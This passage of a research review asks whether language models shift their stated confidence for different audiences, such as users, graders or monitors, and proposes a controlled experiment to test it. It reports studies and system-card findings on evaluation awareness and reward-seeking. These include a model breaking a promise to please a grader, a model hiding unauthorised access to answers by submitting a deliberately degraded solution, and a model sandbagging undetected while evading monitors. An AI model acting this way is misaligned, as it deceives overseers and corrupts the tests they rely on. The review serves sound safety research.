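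Models agree more with users who sound unsure, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which compared wordings such as "maybe?" and "right?" across 106 models. If models treated the user purely as a source of evidence, they should give a hesitant opinion less weight than a confident one.

There is also direct evidence that visibility can change what models choose. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on which fruit a group should display in a room. They assigned each model a private preference, such as an apple, and told it that other members preferred a banana. They also told it either that everyone would see its name and vote or that the vote was anonymous. When four members disagreed with the model, four of the six models conformed more often if their vote was public.

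GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it conformed much more when also told that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Mentioning the evaluation changes the stakes as well as the audience. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any condition. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all well behind current models.

The public vote gave the models no new information about the fruit, so greater expertise among the other members can't explain the difference. The fruit result differs from the null result of Shapira and colleagues in several ways, including the models, but the most important may be that their questions had right answers and the prompt rewarded giving them. Nothing rewarded the fruit voters for sticking to their preference. A confidence report could resemble either case. In principle, one level of confidence is right, but users rarely check it,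 and a model may have little reason to prefer one plausible number to another.

### Who is asking

A user can also affect an answer by describing herself without giving any opinion on the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by putting such descriptions before factual questions. A system prompt told the models to be objective and answer accurately. The table shows the share of questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly on three of the five benchmarks.

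| Description of the asker | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 53.2% | 92.8% |
| Someone likely to ask the question | 34.3% | 55.0% | 92.9% |
| Someone chosen at random | 31.4% | 44.1% | 92.3% |
| A sceptical person | 16.0% | 39.7% | 91.2% |
| A credulous person | 14.5% | 41.4% | 92.3% |

Describing the asker as either sceptical or credulous halved accuracy on SimpleQA, although one might expect a model that adapts to its reader to treat the two in opposite ways. The effect on TriviaQA was small. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, was much less stable, and its accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 40.2% to 18.1% when the asker was someone chosen at random.

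Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding a random description of the asker had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, a model claimed to lack knowledge that it had shown without the description. For example, a model correctly answered a question about Parkinson's disease when the asker wasn't described, but said it lacked the relevant expertise when the asker was described as a retiree who worked on Salvation Army records. In 229 cases, a model openly withheld information because of what it assumed about the asker's intentions. Since the researchers selected cases where correctness changed, these counts don't show how often such replies occur in general.

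Since the descriptions suggested no answer, the models weren't updating on anyone's opinion. Their admissions of limits seem to have depended on who was asking, which is close to an audience effect on confidence expressed in words. But a description also changes what the user might need, and some models treated it as a limit on which questions they should answer. In 35 cases, a model took on the described person's identity and claimed, for instance, to know only what an orthodontist knows, which is confusion about its role rather than a signal to a reader. The user could see the answer in every condition, and nobody recorded numerical confidence.

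### From answers to stated confidence

An answer can also change without a matching change in belief. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated a user's stance, such as "I think that's wrong", from any answer the user supplied. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. A bare challenge made answers unstable without moving them towards the correct one.

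This fits the idea that models respond to the content of a claim more than to the user's displeasure. But models may also copy what they read. When Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, the probability it gave that its current answer was true fell by 0.85 on average, to at most 0.15 for the answer it had just adopted. On this measure, the model repeated the user's answer without believing it. This result comes from one small model on 200 trivia questions, and Tran did not test whether the model would have done the same with the user absent.

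Tran also found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked the model to answer again and accuracy stayed the same. It also fell when the user supplied correct answers and accuracy rose. Lower confidence after a user objects may therefore reflect another turn of conversation rather than the user's opinion or presence.

Premise 2 says that the reported number changes with who can see it while the belief stays the same. Deference to users isn't enough to show that models adjust their reports for a reader, since much of the deference in these studies seems to occur even when the user isn't watching. In the one direct test with factual questions, models deferred about as much when only a grader would see the answer.

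That test can't settle the matter for stated confidence, because the number can change while the chosen option stays the same. Suppose a user's objection lowers a model's belief in its first answer from 90% to 60%. The model will still choose that answer, whether the user or a grader will see it. But it might report 60% to the grader and a different number to the user, such as 50% to sound less dismissive of her view or 75% to sound more authoritative. An experiment that records only the chosen option would miss this difference.

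## Graders and monitors

A grader can be a person, a second model or a script that checks answers. Shapira and colleagues used a grader as the alternative reader in their sycophancy test, and the models followed a user's false claim about equally often with either reader. But a response written for a grader still has a reader. Graders determine which responses a model learns to repeat in training, so a model is trained more to satisfy graders than to satisfy opponents or customers.

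Prompts outside experiments rarely mention a grader, so a model usually has to infer that one is present. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated suspicion, that it is being tested and not used in earnest. The term covers three things that researchers measure separately:

- **Representing a test:** the model's activations differ between tests and real use.
- **Mentioning it:** the model writes, in its reasoning or its answer, that this looks like a test.
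- **Acting on it:** the model responds differently because it is being tested.

An audience changes a model's stated confidence only if the model acts on its awareness of that audience. A model could internally represent that it is being tested, or even mention the test, and still report the same confidence.

### Detecting a test without mentioning it

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured representation and mention of evaluation in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They started with 16 pairs of short prompts that differed in who the model was supposedly talking to, such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction in activation space. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

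They used this direction to score both real chatbot conversations and prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Asad and colleagues also used. At the best layer, the score separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. A random direction did not do this. The figure somewhat overstates how well the score works, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck, and at several layers the score did worse than chance. Benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the score may reflect those differences rather than the model concluding that it is being tested. Still, the direction came from prompts that named the reader, which suggests that a model reacts in partly similar ways to the word "evaluator" and to a benchmark question.

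The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). The share of responses rated above 0 ranged from 0.17% for a Nemotron model to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B.

Models were also hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts where their activations looked most test-like. The rank correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. This is partly because nearly all the ratings were 0, which left little variation to correlate with. When the researchers steered activations towards the test-like side, some models mentioned tests more often. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected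 one.

Training seems to make models better at distinguishing tests from real conversations and more likely to show that awareness in their responses. The Olmo models could already make this distinction before developers trained them to follow instructions, and that training made it clearer. The share of Olmo3-32B's responses with some sign that it was aware of being tested rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

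### What developers report about frontier models

Recent system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's safety tests, include findings on evaluation awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several from Anthropic's cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic steered against the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so it was using that representation.

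OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines verbalized metagaming as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the task. Oversight gaming is the special case in which the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. According to GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, as reported by the news site Forkast, that model showed verbalized metagaming more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI notes in a research post that a model may refer to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same piece of reasoning, which makes it hard to tell which of the two it thinks it is in.

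These findings already limit what safety tests can establish. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of Astra's alignment results. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

Monitors often read a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This matters for confidence experiments that treat a private scratchpad as evidence of belief. If a model writes its scratchpad with a monitor in mind, a match between the scratchpad and the stated confidence may show only that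 the model gave two readers the same number.

Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding a breach is very different from answering an ordinary question about confidence, but the case shows a model choosing a less impressive output for its effect on a reader.

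### Praise for caution and praise for competence

Among studies of evaluation awareness, *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying reported confidence. The researchers gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks under pairs of different wordings, at medium and high reasoning effort. They counted an answer as wrong but confident if it was wrong and the model's text contained neither a refusal nor a hedging word such as "might", "unsure" or "probably". They didn't ask the model for a confidence number.

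Two of the six scenarios are relevant here. Both used problems with exact answers, such as modular arithmetic and calendar dates, with 24 runs for each combination of wording and effort. In one scenario, the prompt praised either caution or confident, concise answers. In the other, the "watched" prompt told the model that its reasoning would be reviewed and that it should show its steps. The "unwatched" prompt asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The table converts the reported rates into counts.

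| Wording | Reasoning effort | Right answers, of 24 | Responses with hedging, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for caution | Medium | 15 | 3 |
| Praise for competence | Medium | 15 | 1 |
| Praise for caution | High | 19 | 4 |
| Praise for competence | High | 16 | 1 |
| Watched | Medium | 15 | 0 |
| Unwatched | Medium | 16 | 1 |
| Watched | High | 18 | 2 |
| Unwatched | High | 16 | 0 |

Across both effort levels, the model hedged in 7 of 48 responses when the prompt praised caution and in 2 of 48 when it praised competence. The difference is in the direction expected of a model that adapts to its reader, but it isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

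Ahmed and colleagues also report four confident wrong answers under praise for caution and eight under praise for competence. These counts fit the high-effort runs, where the model gave five wrong answers under praise for caution and eight under praise for competence. Praise for caution therefore produced four fewer confident errors, three because the model got more questions right and one because it hedged. At least three of the four hedged responses under praise for caution were correct, so the hedges did little to warn of mistakes.

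When caution was praised, every response passed the researchers' check that it contained only an answer. The hedging words must have been somewhere else, probably in the model's hidden reasoning. If so, the user wouldn't have seen them, and they couldn't have been a signal to the user.

Being watched had no consistent effect on hedging. The number of hedged responses fell by one at medium effort and rose by two at high effort. At both levels, the researchers report two wrong-but-confident answers for watched runs and four for unwatched runs, but these counts don't fit their accuracy figures. At medium effort, nine watched answers were wrong and none contained a hedge, so by their definition all nine should count as wrong-but-confident unless the model refused seven questions, and it almost never refused similar problems elsewhere in the study. The unwatched runs should have seven or eight.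 The reported drop in confident errors under observation is therefore not reliable.

The watched prompt lengthened the model's reasoning by more than 1,100 characters on average, but it also asked for steps. It changed both the supposed reader and the format of the answer, and either could affect how carefully the model worked. The study also used only one fairly small model and one random seed. With the seed fixed, repeated runs gave identical output, so they couldn't show how much the results depend on chance.

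Another scenario suggests that models don't always express certainty when a prompt demands it. The prompt asked for exactly three references, without hedging. GPT-OSS-20B gave none and expressed uncertainty in 65% of 20 responses at medium effort and 75% at high effort. When a different prompt allowed it to admit uncertainty, it gave no references in nearly 75% of responses. The model's uncertainty about its references seems to have affected its responses more than the grader's supposed preference did.

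### Whether detecting a test changes the answer

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem examined whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. They located activations associated with that awareness in several open reasoning models, then steered the models towards or away from it. This significantly changed how the models handled safety-related requests, and the effect differed between models. A model that treats a request as a likely test might refuse more, to pass the test, or comply more, because nobody would be harmed.

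Other researchers change the prompt. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, took 371 role-playing scenarios in which a character could be honest or lie, and had another model rewrite them to look less like a test. Six models then answered both versions. After the rewriting, Claude Opus 4.1 gave 104 fewer deceptive answers (28% of the total), mostly because it refused more often. The other five models changed much less. Going by the counts, deceptive answers fell by an average of 9.4 percentage points across all six models and by 5.7 points without Claude. (The paper gives 12.4 for all six, but the percentage for one model doesn't match its count.)

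Here the models were more deceptive when the prompt looked like a test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when tested. The rewriting may explain this, because it also changed the task. The original prompts asked the model to play a character, such as an employee or a tenant. The rewriting instructions asked for a short paragraph in the narrator's own voice, ending in a question such as "what should I say when ...?". A model might write a lie for a fictional tenant but decline to recommend one to a person who seems to be asking for advice. Even after the rewriting, about three quarters of the prompts fell below the researchers' threshold for resembling real use.

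An experiment from 2026 points the other way. It tested whether mentioning a test affects what a model does next, using eight open reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts came from four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, temptations to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political statements. The researchers intervened in the models' written reasoning in two ways:

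- They inserted a remark about being evaluated and let the model continue from there. For comparison, they inserted a reflective remark that had nothing to do with evaluation.
- They cut the reasoning off just before the model mentioned a test, and had it continue until it produced a version without such a remark.

Averaged over the models, the answers barely changed. Inserting a remark a third of the way through had an effect size of at most 0.06, and removing one had an effect size of at most 0.12, on a scale where 0.1 counts as small. The share of any type of answer differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between responses in which a model mentioned a test unprompted and those in which it didn't.

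These results are compatible with those from steering, because the two kinds of experiment changed different things. Inserting or removing a sentence changes what the model has written, but may leave its internal assessment of the situation as it was. When a remark about being tested was removed, models often wrote another, which suggests that they still represented the situation as a test. Steering changes the internal state directly. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a model was fine-tuned to behave differently in tests. Steering its representation of the situation made it behave more as it did in tests, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned them.

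The effect also depended on timing. When the researchers inserted the remark at the very start of the reasoning, political answers shifted by 11.3 percentage points towards taking no position. The same remark a third of the way through had almost no effect, possibly because the models had largely settled on an answer by then. This is another reason to expect the results of a confidence experiment to depend on where the prompt mentions a grader.

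Averages can also hide effects that differ between models. On the political statements, GPT-OSS-120B's answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models that changed became less committal. And the models gave few harmful or misaligned answers to begin with, so awareness of a test could improve their answers only slightly.

Models may also think every condition of an audience experiment is a test. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Asking a model to bet on a debate against its own copy isn't very plausible, so Prasad and Nguyen's debaters may have assumed that researchers were reading even their private bets.

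### What the grader is believed to want

A model that is aware of a grader has no reason to report higher or lower confidence unless it also has some idea of what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, a dependence they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to observe in ordinary use because, if the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer.

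The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that they didn't state these beliefs in the prompt because models can distrust claims made there. When a prompt contrasted a grader's preference with a user's, for example, GPT-5.5 took it to be a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. The same distrust could affect any experiment that tells a model in the prompt who will read its confidence.

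Instead, the researchers used fine-tuning, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The documents didn't show how AI models behave, so the model couldn't just copy an example.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
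3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly rewarded.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

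| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise at about the same rate as the copy in the 87% cell, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The documents could also have made honesty more prominent in its reasoning. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

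The researchers found the same trend in coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training, so later versions weren't just becoming more obedient to anyone mentioned in the documents.

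To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had each trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Redwood Research had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

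The results for o3 come from a single training run, and the released model also had safety training. Fine-tuning on documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment changed only what the model believed the grader would reward, not who would read its output or whether anyone would, so the result isn't an audience effect in the sense used here. It does show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader will reward, which is one of the things a model would need to report confidence strategically.

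In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions the researchers examined took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32%. Searching a model's reasoning for the word "grader" would therefore miss some of these actions.

### A prediction for stated confidence

If stated confidence works like honesty and coding style did in these experiments, a reward-seeking model should report whatever number it believes the grader rewards. The table gives predictions of what such a model would report when it thinks its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

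| What the model believes the grader rewards | Predicted report |
|---|---|
| Sounding certain | Close to 100% |
| Sounding cautious | Below 60% |
| A low Brier penalty | 60% |
| Right answers only, whatever the number | No particular number |

In the third row, the model reports its belief because it is rewarded for doing so. It would look well calibrated on any test whose scoring it knew or could guess, but it might inflate its confidence with a customer if it believed sounding confident earns high ratings.

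Comparing private with public reports could miss this kind of reward-seeking, because the model may behave as if a grader were always present.

The prediction may be wrong because quotation marks are a free choice, so a model loses nothing by following the grader. A confidence report can be right or wrong, and a model that habitually reports its own assessment might keep doing so. The broken promises are evidence against relying on that habit, since the late version of o3 usually gave up honesty when it believed the grader preferred a finished task. But breaking the promise made the task possible, whereas reporting a higher number achieves nothing unless someone rewards it.

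As with social desirability bias, it is unclear whether a model would predict that a grader prefers high or low confidence. Two models that are equally aware of a grader could shift their reported confidence in opposite directions if their predictions differ.

None of the studies in this section compared a model's stated confidence with and without a prompt disclosing that someone would grade it. In the nearest result, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining questions when the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit. But that prompt changed the stakes as well as revealing a grader, and the researchers measured whether the model answered, not how confident it said it was.

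## What a decisive test would hold fixed

The simplest test for an audience effect adds a sentence about a reader to half of the prompts and compares the average confidence. That sentence also changes the wording, tone and length of the prompt, and each of these can change stated confidence by itself.

### Wording, tone and length

In the trivia experiment of Meyer and colleagues, rewording the confidence question moved as many as 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. A company that sends every answer below 80% confidence to an employee would have handled those answers differently because of the phrasing.

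Stated confidence seems particularly sensitive to how the prompt asks for it. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, report an average robustness score of 0.986 for stated confidence when they reworded the request for an answer, and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. A decisive test would therefore keep the request for confidence identical in every condition and put any mention of the audience in a separate sentence.

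Some larger models may be less sensitive to how the request is worded. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But these correlations don't rule out a uniform shift, because adding five points to every score under one wording would leave the correlation unchanged.

For tone, Zhang and colleagues prompted three small open models with short remarks before the task. Some criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

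| Remark before the task | Average confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. On a 100-point scale, praise added 3.8 points and irrelevant remarks added 2.3. A researcher who had not tested irrelevant remarks would have credited all 3.8 points to praise.

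Unrelated context can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems and had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution. The model chose the top category, "Almost certain", for 62.0% of the solutions when the prompt contained only the problem. That rose to 68.0% of the same solutions with 128 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem, and to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. A paragraph describing an opponent and the rules of a game could easily run to 128 tokens.

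The size of this effect depends on the scale. The model mostly chose between the top two categories, which are ten points apart, so the rise in the top category's share from 62.0% to 90.4% added about three points to its average confidence. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly wrote 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which added less than a tenth of a point to the average.

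### Freezing the answer

The answer has to stay the same too. On the mathematics questions in the delegation game, most of the growth in overconfidence came from worse answers rather than higher confidence ratings. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a prompt that avoids this problem by showing the model a question and its earlier answer and asking only for a confidence rating, without any reasoning. An experimenter could collect one answer to each question, then reuse this prompt with a different sentence about the audience each time.

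Factual questions suit this test better than debates because showing the model's reported confidence can't change whether its answer is right. In a debate, an opponent who sees a high number may argue differently or give up, which could change the model's real chance of winning.

The sentence naming the audience should come after the answer and before the request for a rating, so that it can't alter the assessment the model appears to store at the end of the answer. A second version could put that sentence in the opening instructions, to test whether it also changes the assessment.

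The prompt should also attribute the answer to the same party throughout. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) recommends presenting the answer as part of the user's message, because models rate it more objectively there. A study of signalling may do better to present it as the model's own, since a model has more reason to defend its own answer.

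Finally, the model's reported confidence needs to be able to rise or fall. The experimenter could pick questions on which it is between 50% and 80%, using a separate set of ratings for the selection. Otherwise, scores that were low by chance would tend to rise when measured again, which could look like an audience effect.

### Separating reader, visibility and stakes

The table shows audience sentences of twelve words each. The experimenter would replace "opponent" with "user" or "grader" for the other readers.

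| Condition | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Opponent, number visible | The opponent will read your answer and will also see your rating. |
| Opponent, number hidden | The opponent will read your answer but will never see your rating. |
| Nobody | Nobody will read your answer and nobody will ever see your rating. |
| Unrelated text | The museum will open at nine and will also close at five. |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which both mention an opponent and differ only in whether the opponent sees the number. Any habit of sounding sure in a contest should therefore affect both equally. Comparing the hidden condition with "nobody" shows the effect of mentioning an opponent by itself. If a study compared only "visible opponent" with "nobody", a competitive habit like the one in the Amsterdam experiment could look like an effect of visibility.

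*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) gives a reason to test graders separately from other readers. Its prompts described researchers evaluating the models, researchers who were only a passive audience, an AI monitor, or no monitoring. The models wrote longer messages for a passive audience and used a more varied vocabulary when monitored. The study measured style and length, so it is unknown whether confidence follows the same pattern.

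A separate sentence in the prompt should state the stakes, in one of three versions. In the first, the model gains a point if the opponent withdraws, which favours reporting high confidence. In the second, it gains a point if the opponent stays in, which favours reporting low confidence. The third has no points. If the reader is a user instead of an opponent, the decision would be whether to rely on the answer or check it, and for a grader it would be whether to award a mark. Hiding the reported confidence leaves the payoff rule unchanged but prevents the number from influencing the reader's decision.

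Three readers, two levels of visibility and three payoff rules make 18 conditions. Adding "nobody", the unrelated text and a prompt with no extra sentence brings the total to 21. A larger study could add a reward for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, to measure how much it reduces any exaggeration.

Each sentence also needs several paraphrases. *AfriSyCo* (2026) used a similar two-factor design to study how often models switch to an answer named in a follow-up message. When the message didn't assert the answer, adding verification cut the rate from 54.1% to 26.8%. Both figures are averages over three families of wording, which the paper also reports separately. It cautions that three families are too few to support conclusions about other wordings.

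Adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of paraphrases. Suppose the true difference between "visible" and "hidden" varies across paraphrases with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three matched pairs, this variation alone gives the average difference a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so this one couldn't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 3.2 points. Sixteen pairs would reduce that limit to 1.4 points.

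Models also give different ratings when they receive the same prompt twice. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a study with one response per prompt can mistake this randomness for an effect of the prompt, so the experimenter should collect several ratings for each prompt.

None of this helps if the model ignores the audience sentence. Comprehension questions like those of Shapira and colleagues can check for this. In a study of confidence, though, they should go in separate conversations because they could reveal the experiment's purpose.

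### A second measure of belief

To call a change in the reported number a signal, a researcher has to show that the belief behind it stayed the same. This is difficult because a measure of the belief may respond to the audience sentence itself if that sentence is in the prompt, but removing the sentence makes it impossible to tell whether the audience changed the belief.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of those answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Most of the shift came from the instruction, and little came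 from where the answer began. One matched sentence would probably have a much smaller effect, but even a few points would be enough to confound the result.

Even asking for a confidence rating can affect these probabilities. In the base models Zhang and colleagues tested, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.62 without such a request and 0.57 or 0.60 with one, depending on the prompt. The instruction-tuned models they tested showed no significant change.

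Probes have a different weakness, because their readings can change with the side a model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers, then had the model process a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. On questions about that topic, the probe's readings flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. The researchers attribute this to role-playing rather than a change in what the model believes.

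This makes probes least dependable in debates, where each model plays a side. Testing the probe on unrelated questions wouldn't reveal the problem. In the other conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, the readings reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The readings changed much less after the model wrote a clearly fictional story, so probes may be fairly dependable for a plain factual question with one added sentence.

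Asad and colleagues had the model rate its answer in a fresh conversation, which removes the sentence about the audience. If the answer is also held fixed, the prompt is the same in every condition, so the rating can provide a baseline for belief but can't show a change caused by the audience.

If a confidence rating from a fresh prompt serves as the baseline, the prompt should repeat the model's answer exactly. Kim and Kang found that replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The fresh rating can also be too low. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash in a separate call how likely its answers were to be right, its ratings averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of the answers were right. Publicly stated confidence that exceeds the fresh rating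 is therefore not necessarily inflated.

Researchers can check any measure taken with the audience sentence in place with two controls. The measure should stay the same when the sentence about the museum is added, and it should change in response to real evidence, such as a note that a reliable encyclopedia gives a different answer. If a measure fails either check, its stability or change in the audience conditions means little. For open models, using both a probe and token probabilities would be sensible, since they are unlikely to fail in the same way.

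### What each result would mean

The first two columns of the table give the change in stated confidence when the reader can see the number, compared with when the same reader can't.

| Change if a high number pays | Change if a low number pays | Belief measure | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Stable | Strategic signal |
| Up | Up | Stable | Imitation of how people talk to that reader |
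| Up | Up | Rises too | Real change of belief |
| Up | Down | Follows the report | Self-deception, or a belief measure that responds to the prompt |
| Differs between paraphrases | Differs between paraphrases | Stable or erratic | Sensitivity to wording |
| None | None | Stable | No audience effect large enough to detect |

Imitation could also lower reported confidence in both cases, for instance if a model has learned to sound modest in front of examiners. The version without points helps identify imitation, because an imitating model should still change its reported confidence there, while a strategic model should not.

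A real change of belief would be surprising in this design, because telling a model that someone can see its rating gives it no evidence about the question. A researcher who found such a change should first suspect that the belief measure is faulty.

### How many reports it takes

If each of two conditions has n independent reports with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, d must be about 2.8 times that standard error. Solving for n gives

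n = 2 × (2.8σ/d)².

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the standard deviation of opening confidence was 15.3 points in private and 16.4 in public. With σ = 16 and d = 3, the formula gives about 450 reports in each condition. They had 120 in each, enough to reliably detect a difference of 2.8 × 16 × √(2/120), or about 6 points, but no smaller.

Having the model rate the same answer in both conditions reduces these numbers, because differences between questions cancel out. If the two ratings correlate at r, the required number falls to (1 − r) times the original.

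| Shift to detect | Independent reports per condition | Questions rated in both conditions, r = 0.5 | Questions rated in both conditions, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,005 | 503 | 201 |
| 3 points | 447 | 224 | 90 |
| 6 points | 112 | 56 | 23 |

If visible and hidden ratings correlated as strongly as the two wordings did in *Look It Up*, 54 to 72 questions would be enough to detect a three-point shift. These figures leave out variation between paraphrases, which would often be the larger problem.

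*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference between conditions question by question, and adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups. With more than two conditions, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes as a generalisation of Miller's formulas. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a version that treats questions and separate sessions with the language model as sources of random variation.

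Reversing the incentive needn't make the experiment larger. If a model's reported confidence rises three points when high numbers are rewarded and falls three points when low numbers are rewarded, the two effects differ by six points. Detecting that difference takes about 223 independent reports in each of four conditions, or about 890 in total, which is the same total needed to detect a single three-point effect with two conditions.

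### From "no significant difference" to a bound

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that visibility has no effect, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some limit. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as three points. One test then checks whether the data rule out a rise of three points or more, and another checks whether they rule out a fall that large. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than three points in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

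The limit should depend on how readers use the number. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale is the smallest change that patients with back pain notice as an improvement. If readers don't check answers that a model rates above 80%, a researcher could count how many ratings lie just below that level. If 5% of answers are rated between 77% and 80%, adding three points to every rating would let those answers through unchecked.

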